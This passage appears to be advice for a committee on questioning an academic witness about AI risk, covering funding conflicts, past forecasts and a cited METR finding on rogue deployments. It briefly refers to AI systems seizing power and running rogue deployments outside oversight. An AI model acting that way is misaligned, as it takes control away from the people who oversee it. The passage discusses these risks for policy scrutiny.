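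The academic may have research money from an AI company, and he has a reputation to protect if he has been dismissing the danger for years, even though he can easily pass for the neutral witness. If he once thought AI was unlikely to pass tests that it has since passed, he should explain what he misjudged. An AI could, however, pass all of those tests and still have no tendency to seize power. The committee can also read him METR's finding about rogue deployments and ask whether it changes his estimate. If it doesn't, he should say what kind of demonstration would.
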